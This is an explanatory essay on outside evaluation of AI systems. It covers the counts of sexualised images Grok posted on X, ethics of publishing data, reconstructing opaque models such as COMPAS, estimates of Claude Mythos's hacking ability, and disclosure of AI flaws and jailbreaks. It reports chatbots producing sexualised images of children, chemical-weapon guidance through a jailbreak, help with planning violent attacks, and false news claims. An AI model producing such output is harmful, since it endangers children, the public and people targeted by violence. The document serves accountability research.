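Bouchaud made claims only about the images collected, but CCDH estimated totals for the whole account. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures. In CCDH's sample, 12,995 images were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH put the number of images Grok had made at 4.6 million, so each sampled image represented about 231. From this, it estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

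Those figures are far less exact than they look. If the sample was random, the 95% interval for images of children runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, later wrote that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material had appeared. This treats the middle of the range as its minimum and replaces CCDH's category, which included swimwear, with a legal one that some of the images might not fit.

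Chance could shift the three million figure by only about 30,000 in either direction, but errors by the AI model that sorted the images could shift it by ten times as much. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that the model scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines how many of the flagged images were truly sexualised with how many of the sexualised images it found. At that score, the true total would be near 2.7 million if all the errors were false alarms, or about 3.3 million if they were all misses. CCDH's staff checked every flagged image of a child by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't find the ones the model missed.

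The number of images Grok posted is less doubtful. The *Times* got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Extending that total by two days at the earlier, slower rate, to cover CCDH's full period, gives about 4.5 million images, close to CCDH's 4.6 million.

The definition is the biggest obstacle to using the three million figure as a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH didn't look at prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok generated from text alone. Musk's bikini picture would probably count too. Bouchaud did read prompts, and found that teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests and other users had then asked Grok to sexualise them. That is strong evidence that the abuse happened, but it doesn't show what share of the three million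 images it accounts for.

Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among 20,000, compared with CCDH's 101 of children. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the most likely reasons for it are that Bouchaud's sample came mostly from before the surge and that the two categories differed. TechSpot reported a much higher figure from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Different definitions and dates may also help explain that figure.

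Deletion can distort a count of public posts as well. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Someone who started collecting that day would have found about 29 of the 101 images, and might have concluded that the problem was less than a third as large as it was.

### What X and the regulators did

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said it would stop the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) repeated the count and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Repeating a count is one of the best uses of public outputs because it tests a company's promised fix on real requests.

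But the count covered only what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics also reported that Grok Imagine, xAI's separate image and video generator, had made far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. Conger and colleagues found that X's restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. If some users moved there, the public count would overstate the improvement.

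Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January. CCDH published its estimate after X's restrictions and Ofcom's decision, so the estimate can't have caused either. Four days after the estimate appeared, the European Commission opened its own case to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In early December, Vergnolle was still waiting for the Commission's outcome.

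Researchers aren't guaranteed access to public posts either. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the platform. Evaluators who depend on a platform's data should save what they need early, provided they are allowed to possess it.

### Whether the evaluator may hold and publish it

PredPol's predictions described places, so publishing them exposed a company and its police customers but few private people. Chatbot conversations can contain far more personal information. The *Post* found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers in its collection. OpenAI had offered an option that let search engines list shared conversations, but withdrew it in the summer of 2025, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. People who sent a relative a link to a conversation probably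 hadn't expected a newspaper to read it, whereas WildChat's users had agreed to publication.

A privacy failure may show only after publication, when a reader traces an anonymous example back to a person. Removing the name isn't enough if the original is still online, because a search for one quoted sentence can find it. Evaluators should publish totals where they can and paraphrase examples. Bouchaud kept a record of Grok's images of minors but did not publish the images, and blurred the extremist pictures in the report.

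Ethics codes also treat material differently depending on how it left the company. For files left open, the Society of Professional Journalists in the US warns that legal access to information does not in itself make publishing it ethical. The British press's Editors' Code bars "accessing digitally-held information without consent" unless the public interest justifies it, and that wording could cover even a server without a password. American research rules exempt many studies of publicly available information from full ethics review, but the Association of Internet Researchers asks scholars to also consider what the people in the data expected. The PredPol story looks justified by any of these standards, though altering URLs, as Mehrotra did, is harder to defend than following a link. An American jury convicted a man in 2012 over email addresses collected from AT&T in a similar way, and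 an appeals court threw out the conviction only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

Journalists may generally accept material from an **insider**, and the Editors' Code gives them a moral obligation to protect confidential sources. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document with examples of chatbot replies the company considered acceptable, including romantic ones to children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. The examples showed what Meta's rules allowed, but not how often its chatbots behaved that way. Researchers can accept such material too, but they usually need approval from an ethics board and should be careful about promising confidentiality. Boston College had to hand over some confidential interviews about the Northern Ireland conflict after the US government subpoenaed them on behalf of British police.

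The codes are strictest about intrusion. Neither journalists nor researchers may break into a system or ask someone else to, though the Editors' Code gives journalists a narrow public-interest defence. Using data that a stranger has already stolen is more contested. In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.ai, a site for AI companions, and the news site 404 Media reported that some users' prompts described child sexual abuse. It could report this without naming the users. The Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, requires researchers to weigh the harm to everyone a study affects, including people who never agreed to take part. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues reviewed more than 20 papers based on illicitly obtained data and found that the papers' treatment of ethics was inconsistent and sometimes absent. A research group offered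 stolen conversations should usually refuse them if it could answer the same question with its own prompts, because the users would bear the risk of another leak and gain nothing from the study.

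## Reconstructing the predictions of a system one cannot run

Leaked predictions and public posts show only how a system handled the cases that came to it. An evaluator who can't run the system can study how it would treat other people by building a reconstruction, a substitute that estimates its outputs. For example, a tenants' group might want to know whether a landlord's scoring program rejects more Black applicants than White ones. If the vendor won't help, the group may have only a few hundred decisions that applicants agreed to share. It could train a substitute on those decisions and then run the substitute on thousands of other applicants.

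### Building the substitute and checking it

1. The evaluator collects what is known about the real system. The best material is a set of inputs with the real outputs, which may come from a records request, a court order or people who donate their own results. A published description can sometimes do instead. *Access Denied* (2025), a review of algorithm audits, mentions auditors who had only the objective that a model was designed to pursue. They replicated the model from that and tested it on invented typical people.
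2. Before building anything, the evaluator sets aside a random sample of the real cases, with enough from each group that the study will compare.
3. The evaluator fits the substitute to the remaining cases, following the vendor's description where there is one.
4. The evaluator runs the substitute on the cases set aside and counts how often it gives the same output as the real system. This share is its **fidelity**, the measure that *Fairwashing* (2019) also uses.
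5. The evaluator turns the remaining disagreement into a range around every result.

A substitute can have high fidelity without being able to predict who gets rejected. If the landlord's program accepts 92% of applicants, a substitute that accepts everybody has a fidelity of 92%. The precision of a fidelity estimate depends on how many cases the evaluator set aside. With 200 cases, an observed fidelity of 92% has a 95% interval of about 87% to 95%, so a careful evaluator would allow for disagreement on up to 13% of cases instead of 8%.

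The cases set aside must also resemble the people the final claim is about. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that a fairness measure calculated on one population can be wrong by as much as that population differs from the intended one. If the two populations differ by 5% on the paper's scale, the measured gap between groups can be off by five points even if the substitute makes no mistakes.

An evaluator who can put a limited number of cases to the real system can use its answers to narrow down a large family of candidate substitutes. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses one such procedure as a baseline. The auditor picks a case on which the candidates disagree, discards those that the real system's answer rules out, and repeats this until the allotted cases run out. Any surviving candidate can then serve as the reconstruction. The paper warns that this approach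 is inefficient and may allow someone to extract the model. Extraction is a fair concern for developers, since a substitute accurate enough for an audit may also be good enough to compete with the original.

### How far the real system can differ

Suppose the tenants' group runs its reconstruction and gets 200 wrong predictions for 1,000 past tenants whose payment records it has. Suppose also that the real program would have given the same answer for 920 of those tenants. The two programs are either both right or both wrong about each of those 920, so any difference between their error rates comes from the other 80. If the reconstruction was wrong about all 80 and the real program was right, the real program would have made 120 errors. If the reverse was true, it would have made 280. A measured error rate of 20% with 92% fidelity therefore means a true error rate between 12% and 28%.

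In general, if r is the reconstruction's error rate, d is the share of cases on which the two disagree and e is the real system's error rate, then:

r − d ≤ e ≤ r + d

The result can't go below 0 or above 100%. The limits hold only if the evaluator knows d for these exact cases. If the evaluator estimates d from a sample, the uncertainty in that estimate widens the range.

Comparisons between groups are less certain, because the reconstruction's errors in the two groups can add up. Suppose the reconstruction rejects 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants, and disagrees with the real program on 8% of each group. The real program could reject anywhere from 22% to 38% of Black applicants and from 12% to 28% of White applicants. The measured gap is 10 points, but the real gap could be anywhere from −6 (22 minus 28) to 26 (38 minus 12), so the evaluators can't tell which group is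 rejected more often. They can be sure of the direction only if the measured gap is larger than the sum of the two disagreement rates. For a 10-point gap, that means fidelity above 95% in each group if it is the same in both.

One overall fidelity figure isn't enough for this calculation. If a minority makes up a tenth of the cases, a reconstruction with 92% fidelity overall could be wrong about 80% of that minority and right about everyone else.

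These are worst cases, and the evaluator can often narrow the range by checking the direction of the mistakes. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proves that a substitute misstates the gap between two groups by exactly the difference in its average error between them, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the reconstruction wrongly rejects 5% of Black applicants and wrongly accepts 3%, and wrongly rejects 3% of White applicants and wrongly accepts 5%. It then rejects 2 points too many Black applicants and 2 points too few White ones, so a reconstructed gap of 10 points means a real gap of 6. If those figures came from 200 cases in each group, the correction would be uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, which still gives a far narrower range than −6 to 26.

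The choice of substitute matters too, since several can fit the same data equally well. *Fairwashing* shows that a substitute can closely match a real model while appearing much fairer than it is, so a company could use one to give a flattering explanation of its product. An outsider could do the opposite by building twenty substitutes and publishing only the one that looks least fair. For evaluators who can query the system, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that reports the highest and lowest unfairness among all the substitutes consistent with the answers so far, then picks new queries on which those two extremes disagree most. Evaluators who can't query the system can still report the range across every substitute that fits, or commit to one way of choosing before they see how unfair each substitute looks.

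### What ProPublica found in COMPAS scores

COMPAS is a tool that American courts and jails use to score how likely a person is to reoffend. Its vendor, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. The long argument over COMPAS has drawn on both its actual scores and guesses about its secret formula, and these two kinds of evidence have not held up equally well.

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 matches and found that just under 4% were wrong. They defined reoffending, roughly, as a new arrest within two years.

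ProPublica had the COMPAS scores, so it could compare error rates by race without reconstructing the predictions. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants low risk.

To test whether race itself was linked to Northpointe's risk score, ProPublica's reporters fitted a formula that predicted who would get a medium or high score from race, age, sex, earlier offences, the current charge and later reoffending. According to that formula, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants who were alike on the other factors. Northpointe had told ProPublica the basics of the real formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

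Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique that mainly disputed which measure to use. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black and 59% of white people reoffended, so a higher score meant much the same thing for both groups. The two sides' figures are compatible. Theorists later showed that an imperfect tool generally can't equalise both kinds of measure when two groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in ProPublica's data (51% and 39%). More information about COMPAS would not have settled which measure matters more.

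Northpointe also complained that combining medium and high scores had inflated the errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only high scores raised the racial disparity to three to one. ProPublica conceded one mistake in the time records, but it affected only four of 10,985 people, too few to matter. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by three authors outside Northpointe, judged that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and had not shown racial bias.

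Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed a larger mistake that all of them had missed. ProPublica had collected criminal records only up to 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped those people if they hadn't reoffended but kept them if they had, which wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data. Without them, the reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the share of medium and high scorers who reoffended falls from 61% to 52%.

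The 45% and 23% figures don't change, because they concern only people who did not reoffend. The error therefore distorted several of ProPublica's other numbers but not its best-known finding. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

### Rebuilding the COMPAS formula

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) tried to work out how COMPAS arrives at a score. In *Distill-and-Compare*, they trained a transparent model to imitate COMPAS scores and compared it with a second model trained to predict who actually reoffended. They also devised a statistical test for missing information and concluded from it that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one important input to COMPAS.

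A reconstruction can be badly wrong if it lacks some of the original system's inputs. If younger defendants are more often unemployed, and the data doesn't include employment, the effect of unemployment will appear in the substitute as an effect of age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to avoid this problem. They had most of the criminal history items, but none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use.

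The vendor's guide gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three scales built from the questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues looked only at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that for most ages the data included someone with no earlier arrests and no answers that raised the score, whose score therefore reflected age alone. If the guide were accurate, the lowest scores would form a straight line, but they formed a bent one. For the general score, each extra year of age lowered the score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.033 points up to about 50, and by 0.021 points after that.

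This undermines ProPublica's claim about race. ProPublica's formula put everyone between 25 and 45 into one age group. By the new estimate, a 26-year-old would score about 0.8 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same answers. If Black defendants in that group were younger on average, ProPublica's formula would have counted part of the effect of age as an effect of race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely improved the predictions, with the typical error falling from 0.573 to 0.562 in their simplest model of the general score. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

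But a small improvement in the average can reflect a meaningful gap between groups. If the defendants were split into two equal groups, an unexplained gap of about 0.2 points between them would produce that improvement, and for a young defendant, 0.2 points is about the difference that four years of age makes. Criminal history also explained little of what remained after age, which left much of the formula unknown. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the vendor could verify their hypotheses.

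Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for the vendor, objected that the researchers had taken a "clearly informal description" in a guide for practitioners as a complete technical account. Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the description was an equation. Rudin and colleagues have the stronger argument, because Jackson and Mendoza explained that the guide did not cover how the model transforms its variables, which comes close to admitting that age has the kind of effect the researchers had inferred.

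A stronger objection from the vendor was that the researchers had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When the researchers switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history, so their earlier conclusion that the score depends only weakly on criminal history now looks less secure.

The two sides also argued over how many of the questionnaire's 137 items the risk assessment uses. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, had said that the assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the items measure a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violent score uses at most 26 items. A single input can be a scale that combines a dozen questions, which probably explains much of the difference between 6 and 26.

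| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Black defendants who didn't reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score | Survives, though people still disagree about whether it makes the tool unfair |
| Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than similar white defendants | No longer reliable, because the formula behind it handled age too crudely |
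| Age affects the score in a straight line, as the guide implies | Almost certainly wrong |
| Race has at most a weak effect once age and criminal history are known | Plausible but unverified |
| COMPAS calculates risk from 137 inputs | Wrong |

### Epoch AI's estimate of Claude Mythos

The COMPAS researchers had thousands of real scores. But when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, outsiders without access had to rely mainly on test results and reports published by people with access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) used that material to check Anthropic's claim of a leap in hacking ability. It estimated the model's general level but could not predict what the model would do with a particular piece of software, so fidelity in the usual sense didn't apply.

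Anthropic had claimed improvement in finding software weaknesses and in exploiting known ones, for example to run an attacker's code. To assess exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

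Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some of the results came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

The index depends on some judgement calls. Epoch AI read several scores off published charts, and it entered a perfect score on one Anthropic test because the company said the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Another test's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its tasks were possible, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks and found that any ceiling from 50% upwards gave a similar result. A harder problem is that Anthropic and its partners produced some of the scores. If they tended to publish the tests on which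 the model did best, the estimate of seven months would be too high, and the interval probably doesn't allow for that.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less conclusive. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget was unclear. It thought the model had improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

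The UK AI Security Institute did have access to the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up over previous frontier models", with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate but can't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI had already included the institute's scores in its index. Confirmation would require running the April version on new tests outside the index. Results from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two days before the review, would not be enough, because it is a different and modestly stronger model.

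Outsiders could settle part of the question about finding flaws without using Mythos, by giving older models the same budget to search the software as it was before the repairs. The security start-up AISLE has reported that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding one in a large program, so the full search would still be worth running.

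### What the evaluator may report, and when a refusal counts

An evaluator should make clear that its results come from a reconstruction. The tenants' group could write: "Our substitute matched the landlord's program on 92% of 200 cases that we had not used to build it, and it rejected more Black applicants than White ones." It should also give the range in which the real program's gap between Black and White applicants could fall. If that range includes zero, the group can't claim that the program disadvantages Black applicants, though it has good grounds for asking the vendor to investigate. If the evaluator has no real outputs to check against, even a careful reconstruction is only a hypothesis, as Rudin and colleagues said of theirs.

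A developer may say the reconstruction is wrong but refuse to release the data that would show how wrong it is. The refusal doesn't make the reconstruction more accurate, and the real gap could still be anywhere from −6 to 26 points. But a general complaint about inaccuracy is weaker if the developer could easily have tested it. The vendor in the tenants' example could run its program on 500 cases that the group chooses and let an independent auditor report the level of agreement for each racial group, without revealing the formula or anyone's private answers.

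A developer's specific corrections deserve attention, however secretive it has been. The vendor of COMPAS was right that the system counted arrests, and the researchers learned something by recounting. The vendor's complaint about the guide was much weaker, because it had published the equation but kept the real calculations secret.

The security risk that justified restricting Mythos Preview doesn't justify refusing to disclose how much Anthropic's partners spent per flaw found. That figure would help to answer the question Epoch AI left open and would be of little use to an attacker.

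## Notifying the developer, publishing and correcting

An evaluator with finished results has to decide when to tell the developer, how much to tell the public and what to do about any mistakes. A sensible order is:

1. Someone who did not run the test recalculates every figure from the saved answers.
2. The evaluator sends the developer the findings, with enough evidence to investigate them.
3. The developer gets a stated time to reply.
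4. The evaluator decides which details could help an attacker and holds them back.
5. The evaluator publishes the findings along with the reply.
6. The evaluator corrects any mistakes, and repeats the test if the developer claims to have fixed the fault.

The first step is easy to skip. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a NewsGuard report, examines whether three voice assistants would read out false claims as news. Its introduction gives the rate as 45% for ChatGPT Voice and 50% for Gemini Live, but the two figures are reversed later in the article. The error doesn't affect the main result, that Amazon's Alexa+ refused every time, but readers can't tell which of the other two did worse. A colleague with the raw counts could have caught it in minutes.

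### Reply, deadline or immediate publication

Journalists normally give the subject of a critical story a **right of reply**, which is a chance to see the findings and answer them before publication, but not to veto them. The main benefit is that a company may spot mistakes an outsider can't. An evaluator who ignores a specific objection will also be in a weaker position if the company sues for defamation.

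The replies to Full Fact's August analysis show how useful it can be to hear from the developer. The charity had asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk, and it listed 39 errors from the first five months. X did not respond. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, and that its prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The point about links matters because a chatbot that can't open a link can only guess what the picture shows, which is a different fault from misjudging a picture it can see.

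Google said that it had retested the same claims on the Gemini website and "they were consistently debunked". But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it and published articles on the claims. Full Fact had already found that chatbots often gave corrected answers once those articles appeared, so the retest can't show what answers the website gave before then.

Security researchers often set a fixed deadline instead, so that a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by refusing to answer. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix to users. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If there is no fix, the team publishes on day 90, or up to 30 days later if the vendor is about to finish one. The deadline is seven days if attackers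 are already using the flaw.

Users still spend those months unaware that anything is wrong. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notices leave out technical details, and CyberScoop quotes Willis calling the policy "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". An AI evaluator could publish a similar notice when a developer doesn't reply.

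The remaining choice is to publish immediately, without notice. This makes sense when people are already being harmed and the evidence is already public, as with the images that Grok posted on X. But the developer then has no chance to point out a mistake before most readers see the story.

A week or two is usually enough time for the developer to reply to a finding about accuracy. There may be no patch to wait for, and a chatbot that gives the wrong voting deadline does more damage every day. A finding that attackers could use justifies waiting closer to 90 days before publishing.

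An evaluator should also withhold some of the questions when notifying the developer. Suppose a chatbot gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the evaluator sends the company 20 of the questions, including six the chatbot got wrong. The company says it has fixed the problem, and the chatbot now gets all 20 right. If it still gets 24 of the other 80 wrong, the company has corrected the six wrong answers it was shown without fixing the underlying fault.

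### Why AI flaws fit the security model badly

Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, used to be a penetration tester, looking for ways to break into computer systems so that their owners could fix them. At an October 2024 workshop, he said that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but he described his process for AI as "write research paper, upload to arXiv", a website where researchers post papers before peer review. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), he said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model's API, since the flaw affects every business that builds on the API as well as the developer. In 2023, Carlini and his colleagues had voluntarily given OpenAI 90 days' notice after finding that ChatGPT could be made to print text it had memorised in training.

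*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies, and the policies seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations (17%). Evaluators who do find a contact may still get no real reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

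A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others. In their study of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who found the flaw has to warn each company separately. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that both programmes' confidentiality agreements restrict disclosure indefinitely and leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company.

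There may also be nothing to patch, since a tendency to repeat false claims doesn't come from one faulty line of code. Google says the same of jailbreaks, which it says need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Both views could be right if a filter stops the known attack within days but a new variant gets through a month later. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

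If a deadline passes without a fix, what the evaluator should publish depends on whether the details would help the people at risk. Publishing an unpatched software flaw at least lets users protect themselves, for example by uninstalling the program. But if a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the people in danger may never have used the chatbot, and the details won't help them. The evaluator should then publish that the flaw exists and that the company hasn't fixed it, but keep the method private.

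### What has been built since the workshop

Researchers had begun to adapt the security model before the workshop. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a process that would cover more than security faults. Ghosh told the workshop that the process would include adjudication, which is necessary for AI because people can disagree about whether an answer is a flaw.

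The workshop also led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), in which Longpre and co-authors from many institutions proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a central hub to pass reports to every company affected. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, describe its approach as "default to disclosure". Under the scheme, people who report flaws could also track whether and how developers respond, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

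Many of the same researchers put part of that scheme into practice in July 2026, when they released FLARE-AI, a website that turns one form into a report for several recipients. The form has six required questions and up to 30 in all, compared with as many as 53 in the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues studied. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged that the site was still a demonstration and that it delivered reports to only a few organisations.

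Its most useful connection is probably to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. The center's specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The center can also add a flaw to the public catalogue that security teams already use. This solves much of the problem of whom to tell, but nobody has yet measured whether it gets AI flaws fixed sooner.

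Anthropic has also opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for jailbreaks that pose other dangers. They attribute Anthropic's openness to outside pressure, after the US government reportedly cut off access to the model over its hacking abilities.

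Developers still judge for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected companies at once and set a limited period of secrecy. Even a neutral body would find grading difficult. Britain's cybersecurity centre and AI Security Institute have asked how anyone can judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

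### Whether to name the companies

NewsGuard has published both anonymous and named results. In 2024 it gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each about Russian disinformation. False narratives appeared in 152 of the 570 answers, and another 29 repeated the claim with a disclaimer, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. NewsGuard withheld the individual scores because it found the problem across the industry. It offered each company its own score for free and asked all ten for comment, but none replied, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*.

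NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* argued that naming the worst performer would draw attention away from faults that every chatbot shares. That is a reasonable concern, but NewsGuard didn't apply the policy evenly. In January 2025 it named the Chinese developer DeepSeek and ranked its chatbot tenth out of eleven, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek’s chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit*, but it still withheld the Western companies' scores.

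On 4 September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) published scores for ten named chatbots. Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said it had kept earlier results anonymous "to encourage collaboration with the platforms", but that the stakes had "grown too high". NewsGuard added that a year of audits had made its data on each company robust enough. Some companies may have cooperated privately, but the silence in 2024 suggests that anonymity hadn't achieved much.

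The names made the results much more useful. The overall rate of false claims was 35%, but the rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Perplexity's rate had risen from zero in 2024 to 46%, while the rate for Mistral's chatbot had stayed at 37%, according to Euronews (2025). Someone who saw only the average would have trusted Claude too little and Pi too much, and couldn't have known that Perplexity was getting worse. Anonymous results, such as GAO's, which identify platforms only by letter, also let every company imply that the problem lies elsewhere.

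Naming the systems tested can also show that a fault is avoidable. In March 2026 CNN and CCDH, the nonprofit that had counted Grok's images, tested whether ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Eight were willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, cited Claude when he told AFP that the risk was "entirely preventable". His argument would have been less convincing if the chatbots had been anonymous.

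Naming a company requires stronger evidence than publishing an average. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false claims had doubled in a year, and linked the rise to chatbots answering more questions and searching the web. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 18% in August 2024 and 20% in July 2025. It then reached 35% in August. Most of the rise came between two consecutive audits, and much of it may reflect which false claims NewsGuard chose that month. A company's results over several months would be a fairer basis for naming it.

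Naming companies hasn't made them much more willing to respond. When Blachez and colleagues named the three voice assistants, Amazon, which had a perfect score, described its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations. OpenAI declined to comment, and Google didn't answer two emails. The web pages for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) list the eleven chatbots tested but not their individual scores, and readers have to fill in a form to get the full reports.

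Evaluators should normally name the companies whose systems they tested. One good reason not to is that the sample is too small to distinguish between the companies. Another is that naming the company with the weakest safeguard would lead attackers to it, but this applies only until the company has had time to respond.

### What to hold back, and how others can still check it

If a finding could help an attacker, the evaluator should withhold the working prompts, their order and the dangerous parts of the answers. The evaluator can usually publish the product's name, the dates, the general type of harm, the number of attempts and the skill they required without adding to the danger. A specialist who didn't work on the study should read the draft, because a computer scientist may not recognize a detail that would help someone build a bomb.

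Readers then need someone they trust to check what they can't see:

1. The evaluator puts the full transcripts, the marking rules and a log of every attempt, including failures, into one file.
2. The evaluator publishes the file's **hash**, a short code calculated from its contents. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.
3. An independent body with secure storage, such as a government AI institute, receives the file and confirms that the hash matches.
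4. Its specialists recount the results, judge whether the answers are really dangerous and rerun a random sample of the prompts if the system is still available.
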